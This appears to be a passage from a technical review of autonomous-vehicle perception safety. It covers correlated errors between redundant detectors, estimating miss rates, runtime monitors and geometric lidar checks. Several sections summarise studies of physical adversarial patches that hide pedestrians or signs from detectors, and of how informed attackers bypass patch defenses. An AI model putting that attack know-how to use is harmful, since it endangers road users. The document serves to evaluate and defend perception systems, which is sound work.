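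Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of small neural networks that classify images. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which contains small color photographs of animals and machines. For each dataset, they trained pairs of networks with the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting the initial weights, and repeated every combination ten times.

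| Pair of networks | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different architecture only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different training images only | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Using different architectures and initial weights made almost no difference to how often the networks failed together. Using different training images helped somewhat, but both halves came from the same dataset, collected and labeled by the same people in the same way. In the most diverse pair on EMNIST, each network has an error rate of about 10 percent. By the formula for two channels, both are wrong on 6.5 percent of the images, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors were independent.

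Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by the two networks' combined certainty. In the most certain eighth, the errors of even the most diverse pairs were almost perfectly correlated (0.99 to 1.0), so when one network was wrong on these images, the other nearly always was too. In the least certain eighth, the correlation was 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR10. Some of the shared errors on the most certain images may come from wrong reference labels, which would make every good network appear to be wrong. If the rest are real errors, they are the hardest kind for a monitor to catch, since neither disagreement nor low confidence reveals them.

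The team then tried to reduce the correlation by adding a training penalty that pushes each network away from the other's wrong answers. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but it also lowered the average accuracy on EMNIST from 91 to about 72 percent. The team could bring the average correlation to zero, but this made the networks less accurate. The best compromise had a correlation of about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point.

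Adding more networks helped little. Five separately trained networks were each wrong on about 9 percent of the letters, and all five were wrong together on about 4 percent. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million.

A last experiment simulated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation dropped to about 0.25. The networks were wrong on 18 to 30 percent of the digits, because some views are hard to read. All five were wrong on the same digit about 3 percent of the time, roughly 30 times the product of their error rates. Different views lowered the correlation much further than different training images did, and without a penalty in training, but they did not eliminate the correlation.

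These are toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than five views of a digit. The networks also erred on at least about 9 percent of the images, while a driving system has to miss far fewer objects, and rarer errors can be more or less correlated. The experiments count two networks as failing together whenever both are wrong, but if one reads an "O" as a "Q" and the other reads it as a "D", a consistency check would detect the conflict. This distinction doesn't matter when both networks miss an object, because two empty outputs always agree.

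The experiments refute the idea that separate training or a different architecture is enough for independence. A safety argument based on a near-zero correlation needs measurements from the actual channels to support it. Showing that ρ is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### What two channels can share

An engineer can find many common causes of failure before measuring anything, by listing what two channels share. For the sensors, the 2026 taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues helps by sorting camera, lidar and radar faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. Studies it reviews found that heat shifts the calibration of both lidar and radar. They also found that water and dust on a radar's surface impair it too, although radar copes better with bad weather than cameras and lidar do.

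The taxonomy doesn't cover what the channels' neural networks have in common, so the table adds training data, labels and the specification, with a test for each cause.

| Shared cause | Example of a matching error | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and dirt | Fog hides a parked car from both camera and lidar | Count joint misses separately for fog, rain, spray and low sun |
| Calibration | Both sensors take their mounting position from one file, which contains an error | Replay a recording with the same shift in both calibrations |
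| Timing | Both streams arrive 0.1 s late but carry current time stamps | Replay a recording with the same delay in both streams |
| Training data | Neither network has seen a truck lying on its side | Stage encounters with objects that are rare in both training sets |
| Labels | Annotators drew boxes on lidar data, and the team reused them for the camera | Have people label a sample of images without the lidar data |
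| Specification | The requirements for both channels leave out some kinds of object | Stage an encounter with each kind that the requirements omit |

In the timing example, a car at 25 m/s travels 2.5 m during the delay, so both sensors place a stopped trailer 2.5 m too far away. Their readings agree, so the residual is zero, as with the common range offset earlier.

Reused labels are an easily overlooked cause of shared failures because the sensors they affect have nothing physical in common. If a distant pedestrian returns too few laser points for an annotator to notice, a camera network trained on the same labels learns to miss the people the lidar misses.

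A shared pretrained model has a similar effect. Developers often take a large network that someone else trained on general images and adapt it to their own task. Two camera detectors adapted from the same network share most of their training data, even if the developers adapted them on separate recordings. The experiments on EMNIST and CIFAR10 suggest treating such a pair as highly correlated until tests show otherwise.

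The specification can cause a failure whatever types of sensor a system uses, as it did in the 2016 Williston crash, where the car had both a radar and a camera.

Possenti and colleagues also published a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity, can affect several consecutive frames, and labels the frames it alters. An engineer could add fog to the camera and lidar data of the same scene and count the objects that both channels then miss. Their examples show what the altered data look like but don't measure how detectors respond. Simulated faults also can't show how often a cause occurs on the road, and they cover only causes that someone has thought of.

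### Counting joint misses by encounter

To measure the correlation, engineers run both channels on the same labeled encounters and sort these into four groups by which channels had a persistent miss. Here is an invented result for 10,000 encounters:

| | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A detects | 9,962 | 18 |
| A misses | 8 | 12 |

In 10,000 encounters, channel A missed 20 objects and channel B missed 30. If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 20 × 30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.06, but there were 12. B also missed 60 percent of the objects A missed, A missed 40 percent of those B missed, and the correlation between their misses is 0.49. A cross-sensor check could have reacted only to the 26 encounters in which one channel missed the object and the other detected it.

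Even with no joint misses, the test would provide little information about the correlation. If B detects all 20 objects that A missed, B could still miss up to 14 percent of the objects that A misses (at 95 percent confidence). The number of A's misses limits the precision, and the thousands of encounters in which both channels detected the object add almost nothing. Engineers therefore learn more by searching for objects that A misses and running B on those.

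Counting misses by frame instead of by encounter can hide a strong correlation. For example, suppose two channels each behave like the earlier detector, which always misses one object in a thousand and misses the others in 5 percent of frames at random. Half of the always-missed objects are the same for both channels. Nearly all missed frames are brief, independent flicker, so the correlation per frame is only 0.009. If a miss is counted only when it lasts a whole encounter of 14 frames, almost all the misses are always-missed objects, and the correlation is 0.5. A team that relied on the per-frame figure would conclude that the second channel catches 99 percent of the dangerous misses, but it catches only half.

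Pooling all conditions is also a problem because, as the fog example showed, the overall correlation then depends on how much fog the test contained. A separate table for each condition shows whether the channels fail independently within it. If they do, the remaining dependence comes from the mix of conditions, which engineers can estimate from weather records for the area where the vehicle will drive.

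For a stable misclassification, the data in the four groups has to include which wrong class each channel reported. If one channel labels a cyclist "pedestrian" and the other labels it "vehicle", both are wrong, but the check still raises an alarm because the labels differ.

### Estimating misses without reference labels

All of these counts need reference labels, which take time to produce and leave out some objects. Redundant sensors offer a way to estimate miss rates without labels. This method is tempting because a vehicle fleet collects the necessary data during ordinary driving.

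The simplest version comes from wildlife research. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. They then make a second catch and count how many of those fish carry a mark. Sensors A and B can play the part of the two catches. Suppose each finds 900 objects, and 850 of these are the same. A found 850 of B's 900 objects, or 94.4 percent. If A finds the same share of all objects, its 900 detections are 94.4 percent of the total:

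N = 900 × 900 ÷ 850 = 953

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The two sensors together found 900 + 900 − 850 = 950 different objects, so both missed about 3.

The calculation assumes that A is as good at finding the objects B missed as the ones B found, which means that the sensors miss objects independently. If there were really 1,000 objects, both sensors missed 50 of them, and each has a miss rate of 10 percent instead of the estimated 5.6. Their misses then have a correlation of 0.44. That is lower than Gottschalk and colleagues measured for their most diverse pairs of networks, but the calculation still leaves out 47 of the 50 shared misses. If there were 2,000 objects and both sensors missed 1,050 of them, the counts would still be 900, 900 and 850. The detections do not depend on how many objects both sensors always miss, so no calculation from them alone can recover that number.

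Berk and colleagues (2018) describe a more general method that also allows for ghosts. It divides the surroundings into areas and treats whether each area contains an object as unknown. For each moment, it records only which sensors report an object there. It then uses Bayesian inference to find the detection and false-alarm probabilities that best explain how often each pattern of reports occurs. In a simulated test, the method recovered the true values. Berk and colleagues state that it gives correct results as long as its model of the dependence between sensors is adequate.

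That condition is hard to check with only three sensors. They can produce eight patterns of reports, and because the frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, the data supply seven independent numbers. The simplest model, which assumes independent errors, also has seven unknowns: how often an object is present, and a detection and a false-alarm probability for each sensor. It can therefore usually fit the data exactly whether or not the errors are independent, so a perfect fit is not evidence of independence. Any parameter for the correlation is an eighth unknown, which the seven numbers cannot determine without a further assumption. Five sensors supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which is enough to test some kinds of dependence, but few vehicles have five sensors that each detect the same objects on their own.

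Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried the approach on Waymo's published driving data. They converted each sensor's list of objects into a record of which areas were occupied and estimated the reliabilities from those records. Some estimates came close to the correct values, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. Without labels, an engineer would not know which parameters to trust.

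Engineers can still use the method to compare the same sensors over time. If A's estimated miss rate doubles after a software update, something has probably changed, even if the estimates before and after the update are both too low. They can also apply the method to staged encounters, where they know the true number of objects. An estimate of 953 in a test with 1,000 objects would show how far the independence assumption fails for those sensors, but only for the kinds of object in the test.

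## Testing against physical patches that fool a detector in every frame

Fog, rare objects and missing labels cause errors by accident, at rates that depend on where a vehicle drives. People place physical adversarial patches deliberately, so recordings of ordinary traffic provide almost no information about how often patches will appear or how they will affect a detector. Engineers therefore have to test the detector by printing patches and driving toward them.

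Digital noise consists of small changes to an image's pixel values. To use it against a car, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the detector, and has to keep up with changing images. A patch is a physical object carried by a van or person, so the camera records it in every frame. If it fools the detector once, it will probably do so again in the next frame, which shows nearly the same view. The error can then be as steady as a correct output. But distance, angle and light change during an approach, and only physical tests can show whether a patch keeps working.

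### Approaches to a person with a printed patch

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, drove at about 7 km/h toward a person standing still with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. A phone in the car filmed the approach from 20 m away until contact. When the sheet was blank, YOLO v4-tiny, a small detector, found the person with confidence above 0.9. When the sheet carried the patch, the detector missed the person in every frame from just under 4 m until contact. The longest unbroken miss lasted 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds. With three patches from earlier studies, the longest misses in the same setup lasted between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds.

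The blank sheet is an important control because any sheet of paper covers part of the body. In separate tests on stored images, the team pasted random noise onto every person, and eight detectors missed at least one person completely in 16 to 23 percent of the images. Without a control, researchers would attribute such misses to their patch.

The distance over which a patch works matters more than how long it works. With the reaction time and braking of the trailer example, a car at 7 km/h stops within 1.3 m, so a miss over the last 4 m can end in a collision if the car forgets its earlier detections. At 50 km/h the car needs 23 m to stop and has to react long before this patch takes effect. The stopping distance reaches 4 m at about 16 km/h, so the result matters more for delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and parking cars than for city traffic.

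A temporal check could still catch this error if the detector had kept detecting the person until they were 4 m away. The rule that an object may vanish only at the image border or behind another object would fire, giving the car 1.4 seconds to react at 7 km/h. The flicker assertion would not fire, because a single disappearance is only one transition. To escape both checks, a patch has to work from the moment the person comes into range.

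In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) filmed people in patterned clothing from cameras mounted 3 and 5 m above the ground, as in surveillance. The detector found people in every frame when they wore plain clothes. When they wore the patterned clothes, it found them in 9 percent of frames when they stood, 16 percent when they ran and 36 percent when they walked. Detections of a walking person therefore flicker, and a monitor could use that inconsistency to catch the error.

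### Detectors and trackers that combine frames

Some detectors merge information from several frames before they report an object, which might smooth out the effect of a patch. Huang and colleagues tested one of them, the 3D detector Sparse4D-v3, on a small part of the recorded nuScenes driving data, with no physical patch on the road. The detector's failure rate was 36.0 percent without a patch and 65.8 percent with the new pattern. If the detector still missed everyone it had missed without a patch, the pattern hid almost half of the people that the detector would otherwise have found.

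Two older patterns left the failure rate at 36.2 percent. Huang and colleagues say this is because the patterns' effect varies from frame to frame and the detector's fusion filters it out. They designed their own pattern to cause long unbroken failures. But a shirt pattern from an earlier study, made without that aim, reached 64.6 percent, so the explanation is incomplete. The failure rate doesn't show whether anyone stayed hidden for a whole encounter.

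The team also ran four trackers on simulated video of an intersection and recorded the longest time that each one lost a person.

| Tracker | What it relies on | Longest loss, plain clothes | Longest loss, patterned clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | the detector's boxes | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | the detector's boxes, including uncertain ones | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | similarity of image regions across frames | 13 frames | 13 frames |
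| SiamRPN++ | a stored picture of the object | 6 frames | 8 frames |

SiamRPN++ was barely affected because it uses no detector. It searches each new frame for the object in its stored picture. However, something has to pick out the object before a picture can be stored, so such a tracker cannot help when the detector misses the object in every frame.

### Published patches on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four cars from best-selling US brands, model years 2023 and 2024. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so the team prepared the patches on public detectors. They then drove toward the signs at 5 mph from about 50 m away, in sunshine, on the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted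 as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, with three runs each. The patch never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

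One likely reason is that three of the four cars remember signs. The researchers showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and these cars still treated the sign as present. A patch has to hide the sign at every moment when such a car could notice it. To score this, the team divides the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to notice and remember a sign. If the patch hides the sign in a share fᵢ of the frames in stretch i, then

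success over the approach = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

In outdoor measurements on a public detector, one attack hid a stop sign in 85, 57, 82, 99, 100 and 100 percent of the frames over six stretches of 5 m, listed from nearest to farthest. These rates average 87 percent, but their product is 39 percent. (The paper gives 45 percent, averaged over several speeds and memory times.) The rates for two other attacks fell from averages of 57 and 48 percent to 6.6 and 5.2 percent.

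The product assumes that the stretches are independent, which is unsafe for misses, as earlier sections explained. Suppose a patch hides the sign for the whole approach, but only when the sun is behind the car, which is half the time. The patch then has a 50 percent success rate on each stretch, and the product over six stretches is 1.6 percent, although the patch succeeds in half of all approaches. Counting the whole approaches in which the patch succeeds avoids this error.

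Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance either, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled by two attacks had it. The slow speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had many more chances to detect the sign. Three failed runs are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 63 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The low overall rate is good evidence about published patches prepared without access to the product, but weak evidence about any single car.

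Memory also makes it easier to trick a car into seeing a sign that isn't there, because the false sign has to fool the car only once. One research group's attacks on a public detector scored 45 percent per approach for hiding a sign and 88 percent for inventing one. Once the car remembers a false sign, the remembered sign stays constant, so a temporal check on the remembered output never fires.

### From a fooled detector to a missed stop sign

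In an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, some of the same researchers tested whether such errors change how a vehicle drives (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They filmed patched stop signs along a road and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, then used these rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, none of the five attacks made the car run the stop sign, although the strongest had succeeded 71 percent of the time by the usual per-frame score.

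Most of that 71 percent was not due to the patch. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 m, and the detector, YOLO v2, could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 m. The average for the clean sign is 66 percent, so the patch added about five percentage points. At close range, where the car had to decide, the detector usually still found the sign.

The team then designed an attack that accounted for the whole driving system, which raised the rate of violations by around 70 percent. The simulation may also have favored the car, because it dropped detections at random in individual frames, while real misses tend to come in runs of consecutive frames too long for a tracker to bridge.

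These results justify spending more test time on accidental persistent misses than on patches. A published patch that someone prints and sticks to a sign will probably not fool a given commercial car. But an average success rate over many attacks understates the risk to a system that someone wants to attack, since an attacker can try several and keep the one that works. For the car that failed, the relevant success rate is 100 percent, and the same patch may work on every car with the same software. Patch testing matters most for slow vehicles in public places that depend on one camera model, because a patch there only has to work over a few meters.

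### What consistency-based defenses need

A defense that compares outputs can detect a patch only if the patch affects those outputs differently. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on images from the left, center and right cameras at two successive moments to detect irregularities where the views overlap and changes over time that don't fit normal driving. Because the classifier works from images, it also suits systems that don't output a list of objects. It can detect a patch only if the patch lies in the overlap or its effect varies over time. Noise added to one camera's images would make them inconsistent with the neighboring camera's, but a printed patch is a real object that both cameras record in the right place.

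*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, 2023) combines a detector that judges whether a single image contains an attack with a majority vote over the frames of a video. As with voting on class labels, the vote does not correct errors that persist across frames, so a patch that the attack detector misses in every frame also goes undetected after the vote.

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, compare the detector's output with that of other networks, which look for the parts of objects:

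1. One set of networks finds heads, limbs and torsos, or bumpers, roofs and wheels, and groups them into one set per object.
2. The system matches these sets with the detected and tracked objects.
3. Parts without an object, an object without parts, or a mismatch of class raises an alarm.
4. A further network checks that the parts move over time as they should for that class.

If a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector in every frame, this defense can still detect the pedestrian from the head and limbs, so it is one of the few consistency checks that can react to a persistent miss. It only works if its own networks are not fooled by the same patch and the object has visible parts of a kind it knows, so it would not help with a mattress on the road. PercepGuard compares an object's class with its movement, which requires a track, so it can't react to a hidden object.

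Muller and colleagues' defense detected 99.5 percent of digital attacks and about 94 percent of physical ones in tests against attackers who didn't know about it. The false-alarm rate for autonomous vehicles was 1.8 percent. If that rate applies to single frames, a system running at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm about every six seconds. The defense cannot detect invented objects, because a realistic fake object also has parts.

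*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports physical attacks that passed several consistency-based defenses. These attacks, and the proof that under some conditions no anomaly detector can recognize falsified sensor data, show that such defenses offer no general guarantee. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that no single mechanism covers all attacks.

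### How to judge a claimed defense

An assessor should first find out whether the people who attacked the defense knew how it worked, because a defense that stops uninformed attackers may fail against informed ones. Defensive distillation, a way of training networks, cut the success of attacks on one network from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent in its original evaluation, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Muller and colleagues now list it among the defenses that an informed attacker can evade. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) examined 11 patch defenses and similarly found that attacks adapted to a defense could substantially bypass it, although defenses with complex or randomized models held up relatively well.

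A defense can perform much worse against patches designed by people who know about it. NAPGuard, a program that looks for patches in images, flagged 378 of 525 real-world images containing an older pattern. It flagged only one of 525 images containing a pattern by Huang and colleagues, who knew about NAPGuard when they designed it. Testing a defense therefore requires attackers who know its design and thresholds, have enough time, and preferably don't work for the team that built it. If they fail, the result still covers only the attacks they tried.

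Muller and colleagues did test attackers who knew their defense, but they compare the result with two different baselines. In the paper's summary, they report that these attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers. In the introduction, they report that the changes had to be 49.9 percent stronger than an attacker who ignores the defense would need. The choice of baseline matters because an attacker might easily manage a 50 percent increase, while a thirtyfold increase may be impractical outdoors.

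Tests should also use physical objects in conditions like those where the vehicle will drive. Cao and colleagues found that the defense NAPGuard had an average precision of 99 percent on the kind of images it was trained on, but between 43 and 58 percent on four driving datasets. Another defense, PAD, blacks out whatever it identifies as a patch. On one set of KITTI images, switching PAD on raised the share in which a person went completely undetected from 38 to 51 percent. A defense can be good at spotting patches without helping the vehicle find the object, so an assessor should check whether the vehicle still finds it. In the 2025 benchmark, precision on the attacked object reflected a defense's performance better than accuracy at detecting patches did.

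Finally, the score has to cover whole approaches and count encounters, not frames. Suppose a patch hides the trailer from the 25 m/s car for the full 100 m. Without braking, the car covers this distance in 40 frames, and it can stop in time only if the alarm comes in the first 14. A defense that raises an alarm only in the last 26 frames flags 65 percent of the attacked frames but has zero coverage, while one that raises an alarm only in the first three flags 7.5 percent and has 100 percent coverage.

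As in the test of two channels, a small number of cases limits what the results can show, and repeated approaches to the same patch test the defense against only that patch. A useful test varies the patch, the light and the angle. It also includes approaches to blank sheets, posters and printed shirts to check for false alarms, because operators will soon turn off a defense that stops the car for every advertisement on a bus.

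## Adding checks that use other evidence

If tests reveal persistent misses or stable misclassifications, an engineer can retrain the detector, lower the vehicle's speed, or add a check that uses evidence other than the detections. Such a check can catch an error only if its evidence differs from what it would be in a scene where the same detections were correct. It also has to keep working when the detector fails, which depends on what the two share, such as a sensor, training data, labels or part of a network. The evidence that is easiest to obtain usually comes from inside the detector, so a check that uses it also shares the most with the detector.

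### Signals inside the detector

A detector's network computes many intermediate values, called activations, before it reports any boxes. These may contain evidence of a trailer even if the trailer's final score stays below the confidence threshold. A monitor that reads activations could therefore distinguish a missed trailer from an empty lane, which is impossible from the detections alone.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built such a monitor for CenterPoint, a lidar detector, without changing the detector itself. It works in four steps:

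1. While the detector processes a lidar scan, TRIM copies the activations at two early stages of the network. Together these have 384 channels, each of which is a map of the surroundings.
2. For each channel, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the whole map. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
3. A small network takes these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, and outputs a probability that the detector is missing at least one object.
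4. TRIM raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The small network was trained on nuScenes labels. Yatbaz and colleagues count a road user as missed if the detector reports nothing of the same class within 3 m, so a cyclist it classifies as a pedestrian also counts as missed. They include only road users up to 50 m ahead, which excludes the trailer in the example.

The usual score for such a monitor is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a random frame with an error as riskier than a random frame without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. TRIM reaches 0.704, and a version that uses only the current frame reaches 0.686.

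The effect on the road depends on the threshold. The test set has 6,019 frames, and the detector misses something in 918 of them, or 15.25 percent. The table applies the measured false-alarm rates to these frames.

| Error frames with an alarm | False-alarm rate | All frames with an alarm | Alarms that are right | Errors among frames without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 28% | 27% | 11% |
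| 80% | 0.502 | 55% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

In the last row, TRIM raises an alarm in 872 of the 918 error frames and in about 3,872 of the 5,101 error-free ones. Only 18 percent of its alarms are right. Since 15 percent of all frames contain an error, an alarm adds little information. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 4 percent of those frames contain an error. But TRIM raises an alarm in about four out of five frames, which is too often for a vehicle to slow down each time.

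Scoring by encounter could make such a monitor look much better than it is. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 79 percent of frames would raise at least one within any three frames 99 percent of the time, so it would appear to cover nearly every persistent miss. An engineer therefore has to compare the coverage with the share of error-free encounters that also trigger an alarm.

Part of TRIM's signal may reflect how difficult a scene is. When Yatbaz and colleagues used low detector confidence as a warning, the AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that frames with errors contain more objects and so have a higher maximum confidence. A monitor that has learned to raise alarms in crowded scenes would be of little use for one overturned truck on an empty highway. The truck would also fill only a small part of each map, so it would hardly change the averages.

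TRIM uses the same lidar, network and type of labels as the detector it monitors. If fog or a gap in the training data keeps the network's early stages from responding to an object, TRIM has no signal to use. It needs very little compute, though. Calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card, and running the small network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to other evidence.

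A safer use of the alarms is to choose which recordings people should label. At the threshold that catches half of the errors, labelers would need to review about 365 frames with alarms to find 100 error frames, compared with about 656 frames picked at random.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A network is more likely to err on inputs that differ from its training data. A monitor can look for these out-of-distribution inputs without knowing the correct output.

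Yatbaz and colleagues included a simple monitor of this type for comparison. It stores the activation statistics of training frames in which the detector missed nothing and measures how far the current frame is from the 50 most similar ones. Its AUROC was 0.617. When set to catch 95 percent of the errors, it also raised an alarm in 87 percent of the error-free frames.

One reason for the weak result is that an input's unfamiliarity doesn't reliably predict whether the detector will make an error. A detector may handle its first snow-covered road well but mislabel an ordinary-looking cyclist in a long coat. Trucks crossing a highway are ordinary too, so a monitor for unusual inputs would probably not have flagged the truck in the 2016 Williston crash. It is more likely to flag an overturned truck, heavy smoke or a garish patch, provided that the unusual part fills enough of the image.

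The distance a monitor measures between an input and the training data also depends on how the monitor represents the input. If it uses the detector's own activations, and the detector's network responds to an overturned truck much as it does to bare road, the distance will be small and the monitor may miss the truck. Using a separate network for the monitor removes this weakness, but both networks still read the same camera, which may be dirty or blinded.

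### A second model with reference images

Kapoor and colleagues check rules using embeddings from a second, pretrained model. A condition, such as a robot's gripper being empty, counts as true while the current image's embedding is within a set distance of the nearest reference image's embedding. In one example, the limit is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the limit, so a rule that the gripper must always be empty is broken in that frame, when the robot has grasped the object.

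The results depend on that limit, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways. The first picks the value that best balances missed and false detections on labeled runs. The second is conformal prediction, in which the engineer records the largest distance at which the condition was really true in each calibration run, then sorts these values. With 100 runs and a target of 95 percent, the limit is the 96th smallest value. A new run then has at least a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit whenever the condition is true. In a simulated navigation task, conformal prediction raised the share of true cases found from 83 to 93 percent but lowered the share of reports that were right from 87 to 79 percent.

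The guarantee applies only when new runs are of the same kind as the calibration runs. It therefore doesn't cover types of hazard that were absent from calibration, and persistent misses are most likely with those hazards.

The embedding rules had an average F1 score of 0.817 across three simulated manipulation settings. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of reports that are right. Two monitors for unusual inputs scored 0.790 and 0.751, so specifying the condition with reference images improved the score only modestly. On recordings of real robots, the rules scored 0.813 and a vision-language model scored 0.390. The rules recovered the order of the steps in four of five recordings and failed in the other, where the embeddings of different steps overlapped.

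None of these tests involved errors by a driving system's detector. A driving rule could require the detector to report an obstacle whenever the image resembles reference images of a blocked lane. That could reveal a persistent miss, but someone would first have to think of a case such as an overturned truck and supply a picture of it. Distant obstacles may also be hard to catch this way, because a trailer 2.5 m wide takes up about 2 degrees of the view at 65 m and may barely affect the embedding of the whole image. The second model also must not come from the same pretrained network as the detector.

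### Testing whether the road ahead is empty

A lidar beam that reaches the road has passed through empty space. A geometric check uses these measurements to test whether the vehicle's path is clear, regardless of what the detector reports. It needs no trained network, so it treats an overturned truck like any other solid object.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out which obstacles one such method, Depth Clustering, is certain to detect. In each horizontal direction, a lidar with stacked beams returns a column of points. The method starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is road, and calculates the slope from each point to the next one up. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees at some point, the method marks that point and all the points above it as an obstacle.

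In the main part of the proof, two beams hit a vertical surface. The slope goes from 0 degrees on the road to 90 degrees on the surface in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. The check is therefore certain to find any obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit. With the 64-beam lidar in Waymo's public dataset, a height of half a meter is enough at any distance up to the sensor's 75 m range.

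The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must produce a measurable return. Fog, smoke, dust and rain break this condition, as do extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 m from the sensor, so closer obstacles need another lidar.

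The proof also covers only the separation of road from obstacles. Later steps, which group points into objects and remove false detections, could still discard a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, in which obstacles with a risk of collision appeared 7,565 times. Automatic scoring found 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by hand and concluded that none were real misses, attributing 153 to labels that were larger than the object and 10 to one vehicle that the method had split in two. The 7,565 total counts appearances, so the number of different obstacles is much smaller, and it cannot include objects that both the lidar and the labelers missed.

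In the trailer example, this lidar would first be certain to detect the trailer at 75 m. The car needs 65 m to stop, so the check has about 0.4 seconds, or four frames, to raise an alarm.

### From detection to a speed limit

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, connected the method to the brakes. Their system compares the obstacles from the geometric check with those from the learned detector. If the detector has missed one that the vehicle could hit within its stopping time, the system brakes. The check covers a real obstacle of the required height only if the vehicle can stop within the distance D at which detection is certain. With braking a and delay L, the highest safe speed is

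v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated lidar with 32 beams and an obstacle 0.75 m tall, Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). They assume strong braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.048 seconds their own software took in the worst case. Under these assumptions, that speed implies that D is only about 21 m, although the lidar's range is 100 m. With the trailer example's braking and delay, the maximum speed for the same 21 m is only 13 m/s (47 km/h).

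The team then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle that they had deleted from the detector's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start, but there were more collisions at speeds above it. The guarantee applies only to obstacles that stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a crossing pedestrian.

Bad weather lowers the limit sharply. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 7.5 m would permit about 7 m/s in the trailer example. But the vehicle has to detect that its range has shrunk, and they leave that measurement to other work. The equivalent problem is hard for cameras too, as Tesla's degradation detector shows.

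A stricter check would require evidence that the road is clear and treat a missing return as a possible obstacle. In fog, it would slow the car even if it detected nothing. It would also raise false alarms on wet asphalt, which often reflects a beam away from the sensor.

Geometric checks ignore an object's class, so they cannot detect a stable misclassification. They are a strong test for patches that hide an object from a camera model, since a sheet of paper does not change the shape of a van. The monitor gets the full benefit only if it does not depend on the camera. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system in which the safety monitor and the backup controller use only lidar, while camera images go only to the learned controller. If the learned controller uses the same lidar, mud on the sensor can disable both it and the monitor.

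### Unnecessary stops and missed pedestrians

A check that ignores object class and lanes can stop a vehicle for something harmless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) measured this in simulation by placing an obstacle in the neighboring lane and making the learned system miss it. The car finished all 10 runs without a geometric check, but only one with the 2022 check, which stopped the car for an obstacle it would have passed. The car finished seven when the check also received the learned system's lane estimate and only eased off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane. It hit nothing in any of these runs.

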